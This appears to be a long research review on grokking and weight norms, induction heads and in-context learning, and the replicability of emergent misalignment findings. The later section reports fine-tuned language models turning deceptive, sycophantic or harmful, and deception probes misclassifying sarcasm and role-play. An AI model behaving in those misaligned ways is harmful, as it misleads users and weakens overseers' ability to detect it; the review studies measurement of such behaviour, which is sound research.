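In this model, weight decay lengthens the delay, and too much of it keeps the coefficient of the useful feature too small for the model ever to reach the target accuracy. The theory therefore refutes the general claim that grokking requires weight decay. But weight decay usually shortens the delay in transformers that learn modular addition, so the slow growth of a weak feature can't fully explain grokking on that task. The simple model also receives the useful feature as an input, whereas a transformer has to learn to compute sines and cosines.

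### Holding the norm fixed

The most direct test is to set the norm and measure how long grokking takes. Truong and colleagues did this mainly on a small network that had no normalization and learned addition modulo 59. They counted a network as having grokked when its test accuracy reached 90 percent.

They first let the networks train freely. The weight norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of pairs used for training varied from 30 to 65 percent. In runs with stronger weight decay, it also barely changed across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok changed sevenfold. These results make it look as if the network generalizes once its norm falls to a threshold.

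Starting after memorization but before grokking, Truong and colleagues then rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking. The table gives the median number of steps to grok for the lowest and highest learning rates they tried.

| Norm relative to its usual value at grokking | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
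| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at all of these norms, so there was no threshold within this range. The usual value is just the norm a freely trained network has when it generalizes. Holding the norm at that value caused essentially no delay, which suggests that the repeated rescaling didn't itself cause the delays at higher norms.

The number of steps is roughly proportional to *e*^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the relative norm, so each increase of 0.1 in ρ about doubles the delay. From 0.85 to 1.15, the formula gives a factor of *e*^2.25 = 9.5, and the measured factor at the lower learning rate is 9.0. The paper's headline figure of 19 comes from extending the range to 1.30. The formula would give 29 for that range, but growth slows at high norms, so the exponential law fits the ninefold increase better than the headline figure. A few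 runs at 1.30 also hadn't grokked by the 30,000-step limit, so the measured delay there is slightly too short.

Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm matters more than the learning rate. They say the learning rate changes the delay about twofold, while the table shows a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. The comparison depends on how much each factor is varied, but this strengthens their conclusion because they raised the learning rate eightfold and the norm by only about 50%.

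Most of the delay can't be due to large weights changing more slowly relative to their size. A training step of a given size does change large weights proportionally less, so a high norm might slow learning in the way a low learning rate does. But in the same results, an eightfold change in the learning rate had a much smaller effect than this change in the norm.

The effect also depends on keeping the norm high or low. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights only once, the norm drifted back as training continued, and the delay stayed within about 15 percent of normal. Starting with small weights made little difference for the same reason. In *Omnigrok*'s experiment with modular addition, holding the norm constant therefore probably mattered more than starting with smaller weights.

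One of their other claims is doubtful. They say the delay at high norms can't be an effect of regularization, because no setting of weight decay produces norms that high. But they compared those norms only with free runs at a decay of 1 or more, and they report elsewhere that networks with a decay of 0.3 grok at a norm of about 63, the same as in their 1.15 condition. Weak decay might therefore produce the same slow, high-norm state. This doesn't undermine the finding that holding the norm high delays grokking.

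The effect depends greatly on whether the network uses normalization. In a one-layer attention model without it, raising the relative norm from 0.85 to 1.15 increased the delay about a hundredfold, from 718 to 73,966 steps. With LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size, the total norm at grokking was no longer nearly constant, and fixing the norm of any one group of weights had only a weak effect. For example, fixing the norm of the final output matrix at a high value delayed grokking by at most about a factor of two. This makes sense because LayerNorm largely cancels changes in the scale of the weights before it. Nearly all current language models use some form of normalization, so the exponential law probably doesn't apply to their total weight norm.

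The results also depend on the task. Truong and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity, where the answer depends on only a few of the input bits. The norm at grokking again hardly changed with the learning rate but did change with the amount of training data. Holding the norm high or low had about the same effect as weakening or strengthening weight decay.

### One strength of weight decay can mislead

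*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) trains a transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 10, using four strengths of weight decay. It counts a run as grokking if test accuracy ever reaches 70 percent.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

The effect of weight decay on grokking rises and then falls as its strength increases, so a researcher who compared no weight decay with only one of the following strengths would draw a wrong general conclusion. With a strength of 0.01, they would probably conclude that weight decay has no effect. With 0.1, it would look almost essential, since 90 percent of runs grokked, compared with 20 percent without it. With 1.0, it would seem to prevent grokking.

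Ootani reports ten runs at each strength, but a rate of 27 percent is impossible with ten runs. That figure probably comes from another experiment with the same decay, in which 81 of 300 runs grokked. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent, so we can't tell from these data whether the first two strengths differ. The rise to 90 percent and the collapse at 1.0 are much too large to be due to chance.

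Test accuracy in these runs also lagged only slightly behind training accuracy, so the sweep mostly measures whether the network generalized within the 1,200 to 1,500 passes allowed, not how long it spent overfitting.

The same strength of weight decay also has different effects in different experiments. A decay of 1 produced grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformers for addition modulo 113. With a modulus of 53, that was too weak, and the networks needed a decay of 5 to generalize. Nanda and colleagues suggest that there were fewer pairs to memorize, so the memorized solution was smaller and took stronger decay to displace. In Ootani's experiment, which used a much smaller network and a higher learning rate, a decay of 1 stopped the network from learning the task.

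### Whether, when and what

A factor can affect whether a network generalizes, when it generalizes, or what algorithm it learns, and evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. The first two are easy to confuse. Let *T* be the step at which test accuracy would reach 90 percent if training continued indefinitely. A factor that affects when the network generalizes changes *T*, while a factor that affects whether it generalizes determines whether *T* exists. A run of *B* steps shows only whether *T* is less than *B*, so failure to reach 90 percent could mean either that *T* comes later or that it doesn't exist.

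Truong and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier report, which limited runs to 20,000 steps. At the lowest learning rate, none of their runs at a relative norm of 1.30 grokked within that limit, so they concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. But most of those runs grokked by 30,000 steps. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's training penalty raises the same problem. Misalignment returned with longer training, so the penalty may have delayed it more than prevented it.

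Ungrokking partly avoids the problem because the network starts with the general solution. If the network loses that solution, the reason can't be that the run was too short to find it. Varma and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that, with some weight decay, the amount of data affects whether a network keeps the general solution and the strength of the decay doesn't, at least over the range they tested. The result is harder to interpret when a network keeps the solution, since it might still lose it later.

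In some cases, the norm may also affect whether a network generalizes. With a modulus of 31, the smallest Truong and colleagues used in this test, networks held at 0.85 of the usual norm memorized the training pairs but didn't grok within the limit. Their test accuracy was still rising slowly, so this could be a failure to generalize or a very long delay.

There is less evidence about what determines which algorithm a network learns. Nanda and colleagues' networks trained on 60 percent of the pairs show that the amount of data can change the delay without changing the algorithm. The type of regularization might matter more. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the networks still grokked, but their embeddings no longer concentrated on a few frequencies. They suspect this is partly because those networks needed more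 training.

Truong and colleagues found that in freely trained networks, the Fourier pattern in the embeddings strengthened as the weight norm fell. This is only a correlation, and they don't claim that the falling norm caused the pattern. Repeating Nanda and colleagues' analysis on networks held at different norms would show whether the norm changes the algorithm or only how long the network takes to learn it.

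## How much of in-context learning do induction heads explain?

Induction heads explain most of how language models continue repeated text, and they help models predict text better later in a document. They explain much less of a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples. Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean either of these last two abilities, which caused much of the disagreement over Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads produce most in-context learning.

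### How an induction head works

In the sequence "red 7 blue 4 red", where each word or number is one token, the earlier head of the pair, called the previous-token head, stores at the position of "7" the information that the previous token was "red". At the second "red", the induction head matches the current token to that stored information, attends to "7" and raises the logit for "7".

The induction head depends on the earlier head because the model calculates each attention score from only two positions, the current one and the one it might attend to. Without the earlier head, nothing at the position of "7" indicates that "red" preceded it. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore can't form induction heads.

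To detect these heads, researchers show the model *s* random tokens and then the same tokens again. They measure how much attention each repeated token gives to the token that followed it the first time:

score = [*A*(*s*+1, 2) + *A*(*s*+2, 3) + … + *A*(2*s*−1, *s*)] / (*s* − 1),

where *A*(*m*, *n*) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position *n* from position *m*. For the sequence A B C D A B C, the score averages the attention from the second A to B, from the second B to C, and from the second C to D. Shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 0.8. This prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, but several later studies select heads by attention alone.

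The two-head account is accurate but incomplete, even for tiny models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports the results of replacing the heads' attention patterns with idealized ones in two-layer models without MLPs. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss difference caused by removing that head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches (and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65 percent. Letting the head match the last two tokens as well recovered another 10 percent.

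Induction heads in larger models can also choose between several earlier continuations. A text might mention both San Antonio and San Francisco, so finding an earlier "San" isn't enough to predict the next word. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan et al., 2025) tested this with random tokens arranged in repeating chunks, where the same token had different successors in different chunks. Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right successor as the sequence went on. Removing all the induction heads reduced Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

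They also removed a previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick the successor from the right chunk. The earlier head must therefore have carried information about more than one preceding token. Even in this harder task, the correct answer had already appeared in the prompt.

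### Six arguments of unequal strength

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and gave six arguments for the hypothesis that induction heads produce most in-context learning. They rated how strongly each argument supports it.

| Argument | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
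| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | No rating |
| The same heads also do more abstract tasks | No rating | No rating | Plausibility only |
| The weights show how the heads would help | Weak | No rating | No rating |
| Large models resemble small ones | No rating | No rating | Analogy only |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates some arguments higher for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning at all. For example, it rates the evidence from weights as strong for small models, both with and without MLPs, and medium for large models.

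The first argument is that in-context learning improved when induction heads formed. In models with more than one layer, both happened between 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, as in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. (An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token.) Olsson and colleagues suggest that the timing could be confounded, because models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers, which would make other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads.

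To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. In the changed models, each key is a mixture of the usual key and the one before it:

new *k*ⱼ = σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁.

"Smeared" keys mix each token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion learned separately for each head. Each key therefore contains information about the previous token without a head in an earlier layer having to supply it. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they normally lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training.

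This is good evidence for a training claim because the change altered whether and when the ability appeared. However, smeared keys make any pair of neighbouring tokens easier to use, so they might help other mechanisms too. Olsson and colleagues also presented smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models, which leaves open whether large models depend on the same mechanism.

The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from removing heads from small models. Induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning in the small models without MLPs. The result was harder to interpret when the models had MLPs, because the heads and MLPs interact. The paper does not include this experiment for its large models.

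For large models, they instead gave examples of induction heads that also do something more abstract. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model attended to the corresponding word in another language while the model processed a translation. But this head had a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally, so it fits the copying part of their definition poorly. They also didn't test whether removing the head made the model translate worse.

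After the induction heads formed, loss was about 0.4 nats lower on the 500th token than on the 50th in models of every size, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones in the first ten tokens, which this comparison leaves out. Since it gives small and large models about the same score, it probably misses much of what makes large models good at using a prompt.

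### Predicting later text and learning a task

Later text in a novel is easier to predict partly because names and phrases recur, and an induction head can use this repetition. It can't directly supply the answer to a prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that it should name a capital and then recall the right one. This is few-shot learning, which is what many researchers mean by "in-context learning".

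Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two abilities in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They also compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and patched in the average:

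score = (output for the correct answer with the patch) − (output without it).

A high score means the head's usual output helps the model do the task even when the examples are useless. The score is averaged over many tasks.

In seven of the 12 models studied, the top 2 percent of heads by function-vector score had no overlap with the top 2 percent by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. The two scores were still correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads, so a researcher who removes the top 10 percent of heads by induction score probably also removes many function-vector heads.

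To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, they used ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any that were also in the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks that they hadn't used to find the function-vector heads.

Without the exclusion, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. With the exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects.

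The result was different for the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gap more than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as the models got larger. Measuring only one of these abilities would therefore have given the wrong idea of which heads matter for the other.

The comparison isn't completely even, because the two kinds of head are selected differently. Researchers choose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads for how they attend to random tokens, so function-vector heads should matter more for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The name "function-vector head" also describes what a head's output does, not how the head computes it. Induction heads could supply some of the information that function-vector heads use, and other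 heads may compensate when induction heads are removed.

Some evidence from training connects induction heads to function-vector heads. In Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads might keep doing induction while taking on other functions, which would lower their induction scores too. Observing these changes can't show whether function-vector heads need the earlier induction stage. Testing that requires interfering with induction heads during training.

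### Training with less reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by leaving out of the loss any token that an induction head could have predicted. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared in a passage, the model received no training signal for predicting "Dursley" after a later "Mrs". For a model with a billion parameters, this excluded 31.7 percent of the 41.7 billion training tokens. They compared this model with one trained on all the tokens.

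After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 13.3 percent for the model trained without copyable tokens. A control that left out the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5 percent, so losing nearly a third of the training signal didn't cause the gap. At the end of training, the model without copyable tokens was still 66 percent less accurate than the ordinary one and had fewer and weaker induction heads.

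Yet it did almost as well on 34 few-shot tasks in which the model has to generate the answer instead of finding it in the prompt. In some of these tasks, the right answer can appear by chance as the answer to one of the examples, so Şahin and colleagues also tested prompts without such examples.

| Average accuracy | Ordinary training | Without copyable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
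| All 34 tasks, correct answer excluded | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard prompts | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, correct answer excluded | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The averages in the first row are similar, but the results differ greatly between tasks. On the sentence-level tasks, the ordinary model did much better when it could copy the answer from an example and much worse when it couldn't. The second kind of prompt puts a model that copies at a disadvantage, because every answer it could copy is wrong. The results therefore don't show that removing copyable tokens makes a model better at learning tasks. But on prompts where copying couldn't help, the two models began to improve at about the same point in training.

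This is strong evidence against the idea that few-shot learning requires the sudden formation of strong induction heads. It's weaker evidence against the stepping-stone hypothesis, because some induction heads did form and might have been enough to serve as the stepping stone. Function-vector heads also developed, and few-shot performance still depended on them.

The training method may also have penalized copying, as well as removing the reward for it. When "Mrs" reappeared after "Mrs Dursley", the loss counted the continuation only if it was not "Dursley". The model could therefore lower its loss by copying less, and its accuracy at continuing repeated natural text did fall during training. Some of its poor copying could come from suppressing repeated text rather than from lacking the parts that find it.

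Şahin and colleagues also tested how much the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens depends on copying. The ordinary model's gap grew suddenly during training, while the other model's seemed to get worse. When they counted only cases where copying could predict neither token, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared, and the two models did about equally well. The sudden rise in Olsson and colleagues' measure is therefore mostly a rise in copying.

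### Training with more copying

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by adding short copying exercises to the training text. In the forward version, each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The backward version reversed the second half, and a third version mixed the two. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps.

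The exercises had mixed effects on induction heads. The heads appeared about three layers earlier in the model with 0.13 billion parameters and about two layers earlier in the one with 0.5 billion. But at a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the stronger induction heads at its peak, and more of them. This result doesn't fit Sabry and Belz's summary that the exercises "reliably" increased induction activity. The backward exercises produced hardly any heads that copied backwards.

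Including the exercises in training barely changed few-shot performance on 14 standard benchmarks. At a billion parameters, the best model trained with exercises averaged 24.3, compared with 24.2 for the model trained on natural text alone. On 19 simpler tasks, such as choosing an item from a list, the exercises made little difference for the smaller models, but the billion-parameter model did clearly better when trained on natural text alone.

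Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and compared the effect with that of removing random heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks and the perplexity of the intact models on natural text. In each cell, the first figure is for models trained on natural text alone and the second is for models trained with forward exercises.

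| Parameters | Perplexity | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 21.8 / 25.8 | −22.6% / −4.9% | +17.0% / +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | 16.0 / 17.9 | −14.6% / −10.3% | −4.2% / +3.8% |
| 1 billion | 14.1 / 14.9 | −19.5% / −14.5% | −4.0% / −2.6% |

They conclude that models trained on natural text rely more on their induction heads, while the exercises create redundant ones. This is possible, but at the largest size there may be a simpler explanation: the ablation may have hurt the natural-text model more because it removed twice as many real induction heads. They selected the top 2 percent of heads in each layer, which presumably meant one head per layer, since each layer had only 12 to 24. In the billion-parameter models, 12 of the heads selected this way had positive induction scores after training on natural text, but only six did after forward exercises.

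They also didn't exclude function-vector heads, which could account for part of the drop. Removing random heads from the smallest model produced a 17 percent improvement, which shows that the measurements are noisy.

The result is also hard to interpret because the copying exercises displaced some natural text, and models trained with them had higher perplexity on natural text at every size. Stronger induction heads might have improved few-shot performance while the loss of natural text reduced it, leaving little overall change. The experiment still shows that adding copying exercises isn't a reliable way to improve few-shot learning, even when it moves induction heads to earlier layers.

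### Reliance varies with architecture and position

The importance of induction heads also depends on how the model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary 36-layer model of three billion parameters with two alternatives. One was grown from a four-layer model by repeatedly duplicating its middle layers during training. The other is a looped model, which runs a block of eight layers twice.

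They removed heads with the same exclusion method as Yin and Steinhardt. In all three models, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the gap between early and late tokens. Removing a larger share of induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary model on both measures.

In the grown model, this may be partly because duplication creates more strong induction heads. Ten of its 12 strongest came from two heads in the original four-layer network. Removing a fixed percentage of heads would then remove more induction ability than in an ordinary model, even if each head were no more important.

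Kapl and colleagues also removed 9 percent of the heads and measured the effect at each position in a text of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing function-vector heads was fairly constant after the early tokens, but the damage from removing induction heads kept growing, which makes sense because a longer text contains more to copy. Induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting the next token in the grown and looped models, but function-vector heads remained more important in the ordinary model.

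These curves help explain why induction heads look more important than function-vector heads when measured by the gap in loss. Removing heads shrinks the gap only to the extent that they help more late in a text than early on. Suppose removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and 500th tokens. The gap doesn't change, so the heads appear irrelevant. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th, the gap shrinks by 0.15, even though the loss rises less at both positions than it does without function-vector heads.

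Even plain copying may depend on MLPs as well as attention heads. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the strongest induction head from small models and tested them on a synthetic copying task. In three models, this clearly did more damage than removing random heads, but the effect was weak or undetectable in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer often did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, for example, the in-context learning score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

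The effect of removing the MLP shows that copying depends on more than the induction head, but not that the MLP does the matching. An entire MLP is much larger than one head, and removing it may damage many kinds of prediction. A better control would remove MLPs from other layers, or remove only a part of this one that changes the residual stream about as much as the head does.

### What survives of the original claim

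Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as lower loss later in a text, so the few-shot results don't refute their hypothesis as they stated it. There is good evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, by this definition, in models of several sizes. The claim that they produce most of it is well supported only for small models without MLPs. In larger models, removing induction heads usually reduces the drop in loss more than removing function-vector heads does, but that comparison doesn't show that induction heads account for more than half of the drop.

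Induction heads don't explain most few-shot learning in the larger models that researchers have tested. They may still contribute, especially in grown and looped models, and they can help a great deal when the answer is already in the prompt. Function-vector heads have a larger effect in ordinary models, but researchers know less about how those heads identify the task.

It's still unclear whether a model must form induction heads early in training to develop few-shot learning later. Researchers could test this by penalizing attention to tokens that follow earlier occurrences of the current token, which would target the heads' matching directly without rewarding the model for avoiding repetition. If function-vector heads still formed while prefix-matching scores stayed near zero throughout training, induction heads couldn't be a necessary step.

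## Does the result hold for other models, seeds and measurements?

Emergent misalignment, grokking and in-context learning all appear in many models. The mechanisms behind them are less consistent, and even networks that differ only in their random seed can compute the same answers in different ways. Two studies can also report very different rates of misalignment for the same answers if they measure it differently.

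### Four claims to check separately

A study of a mechanism usually makes several claims that another team could try to replicate:

- the phenomenon occurs
- a particular part of the model carries it
- changing that part changes the behaviour
- a remedy based on the mechanism prevents the behaviour

The same phenomenon can arise in a different part of another model, because models may have several ways to produce the same output. A head in layer 21 of a Qwen model has no obvious counterpart in a Llama model with a different number of layers, so researchers have to identify it by what it does. Even if they find a head that does the same thing, it may matter in one model and not in the other. Saldaña Ulloa found induction heads in several small models, but removing the strongest one had little or no detectable effect in the GPT-2 family.

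A remedy can work in a second model for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism. Masud and Parvez's token mask reduced misalignment in both a Llama and a Qwen model, but perhaps only because neither model learned the bad advice. A remedy can also fail when the mechanism is real, if the new model can produce the behaviour in another way.

### Ten fine-tunes or three model families

Ten fine-tuned copies of one model share its architecture, its pretraining data and the features it had already learned. If the result depends on any of these, it will appear in all ten copies but may not hold for other models.

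Suppose the true effect of a patch varies between model families with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and between fine-tunes of one model with a standard deviation of 5. Testing more fine-tunes of one model reduces only the smaller source of error. For the average effect across families, ten fine-tunes of one model give a standard error of 15.1 points, while one fine-tune from each of three families gives 9.1. A researcher with only the ten fine-tunes would also greatly underestimate this error, calculating 5/√10, or 1.6 points, because the data contain no information about differences between families.

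Three families are still too few to estimate well how much results vary between families, and they aren't fully independent, since most developers train similar architectures on similar web text. Ten fine-tunes are better for finding out how much the training seed matters. Haseeb and Tahir's three models shared a starting model and a seed, so they provide little evidence about how results vary across seeds or families.

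### The same answers, scored differently

Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a language model to score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and count coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers under slightly different rules. The table gives the percentage of answers counted as misaligned.

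| Training data | Judge | A score of 30 doesn't count | A score of 30 counts | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad legal advice | GPT-4o mini | 26.9 | 42.0 | 32.7 |
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | GPT-4o mini | 3.7 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | GPT-5 mini | 8.0 | 12.9 | Not available |

For the model trained on legal advice, about 15 percent of the answers scored exactly 30, so the choice between "below 30" and "30 or below" changed the rate by 15 percentage points. The last column avoids this problem by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, because such an average rarely falls exactly on the cut-off. For example, if the judge gives 30 a probability of 0.6 and 20 a probability of 0.4, the average is 26.

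*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an even more extreme pattern, in which the judge scored more than four fifths of the answers either 20 or 30. The misalignment rate then depends mostly on which of these two neighbouring scores the judge gives. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on the log-probabilities the model assigns to fixed aligned and misaligned answers. This measure is much more sensitive, but it can detect a slight shift towards misaligned answers in a model that never writes one.

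Changing the cut-off usually affects the size of a difference more than its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compares misalignment before and after a further stage of training in 75 runs. Misalignment fell in 74 runs with a cut-off of 20 and in 72 with a cut-off of 40, but the average fall was 1.6 points with the first cut-off and 6.7 with the second. If two papers use different cut-offs, that alone may explain a fourfold difference between their effects.

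A misalignment rate also needs a baseline. The aesthetic preferences in the table are harmless, yet 5.9 percent of the coherent answers from a Llama model trained on them were misaligned. Gupta and colleagues got 4.5 percent after training on 200 harmless answers with a scatological theme. They compare these figures with the 4.0 percent that Kaczér and colleagues found after training on insecure code. The comparison is loose because Kaczér and colleagues used a Qwen model, but it suffices to show that a rate of a few percent isn't enough to attribute misalignment to harmful content in the training data.

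Measurements of a model's activations can be just as fragile. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing probes, simple classifiers trained to detect deception. Both probes flagged as deceptive at least 87 percent of sarcastic remarks and at least 87 percent of answers in a game where the user had asked for wrong answers. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe flagged 96 percent of its answers and the other flagged 4 percent. The probes differed only in their training data, so a study's conclusion about deception could depend on which probe it used.

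### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

Two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Afonso Domingues and colleagues introduce EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, with 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test items from the same domain as the training data. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards, they report

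shift = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

which is the share of the possible increase that occurred. A rise from 20 to 60 percent gives a shift of 0.5.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. It also varied between models from the same developer. The average was 0.197 in Qwen3-32B but 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.220 in Gemma-3-12B but 0.079 in Gemma-4-31B. A result that holds for one version of a model family may therefore fail for the next. Some of Ministral's large shift may reflect lost ability, since its scores on capability tests fell by 6.7 points.

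Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions from Betley and colleagues. The misalignment rate on these questions correlated at 0.84 with the average shift, so it's a reasonable guide to the overall size of the change but a poor guide to the kind of change. Among 1,317 pairs of models with matching rates, the median pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where the two models differed most. Testing one model on different samples of items gave a difference of only 0.07. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions on average but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, so a team that used only those questions would have reported that the phenomenon didn't replicate.

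However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. Two training runs that differ only in their seed might also differ by more than 0.07, so some of the variety in these profiles may come from the seed rather than the data or the model. Repeating even a few of the 104 combinations with new seeds would show how much.

For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on good answers to the same prompts, and these models barely shifted. This shows that the prompts and the topic aren't responsible for the misalignment, but any sufficiently strange answers might still cause some. The aesthetic and scatological data test that possibility, so the misalignment that Gupta and colleagues found after harmless training doesn't necessarily contradict these controls.

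### A replicated phenomenon without its signature

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, but the rapid recovery they first observed was largely an effect of answer length. More seeds wouldn't have revealed this, because every run would have used the same long safe answers. Longer answers contain more training tokens, which might be why 40 examples seemed to be enough for recovery. The judge might also score long answers more generously. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

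They also looked for a proposed sign of the mechanism. In 2025, Turner and colleagues had reported that an adapter's weights turn sharply during training at about the time misalignment appears. To detect a turn at step *t*, Rao and colleagues compared the weight vector *v* five steps earlier and five steps later:

cos(*v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ, *v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ).

The measure is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. It spiked around step 200 when the model first trained on risky advice, but not when the model then trained on safe advice or when it trained on risky advice again. The spike reportedly didn't coincide with the change in misalignment.

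This casts doubt on the turn as a general sign of misalignment but doesn't conclusively refute it. The spike comes from a rank-1 adapter but is compared with a misalignment curve from a rank-32 adapter. Also, when the answers weren't matched in length, the model stayed aligned during the second round of risky advice, so we wouldn't necessarily expect a spike there. Measuring both quantities in the same length-matched runs would be a fairer test.

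### Two ways to add on a circle

The rotation account of modular addition had much better support, but it doesn't describe every network that learns the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave every position the same fixed attention. Both represented the numbers as points on circles, as Nanda and colleagues had found, but only the kind with ordinary attention added them by rotation, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm.

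The network with fixed attention used what they call the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two points on the circle, which gives the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 3 and 5, of 2 and 6, and of 10 and 10 all lie on one line through the centre, because each pair adds up to 8. The network can therefore find the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls. The two algorithms score a candidate answer *c* differently:

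Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance is zero for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The network makes up for this by combining several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8 percent with only one circle left in place and 91.4 percent with three.

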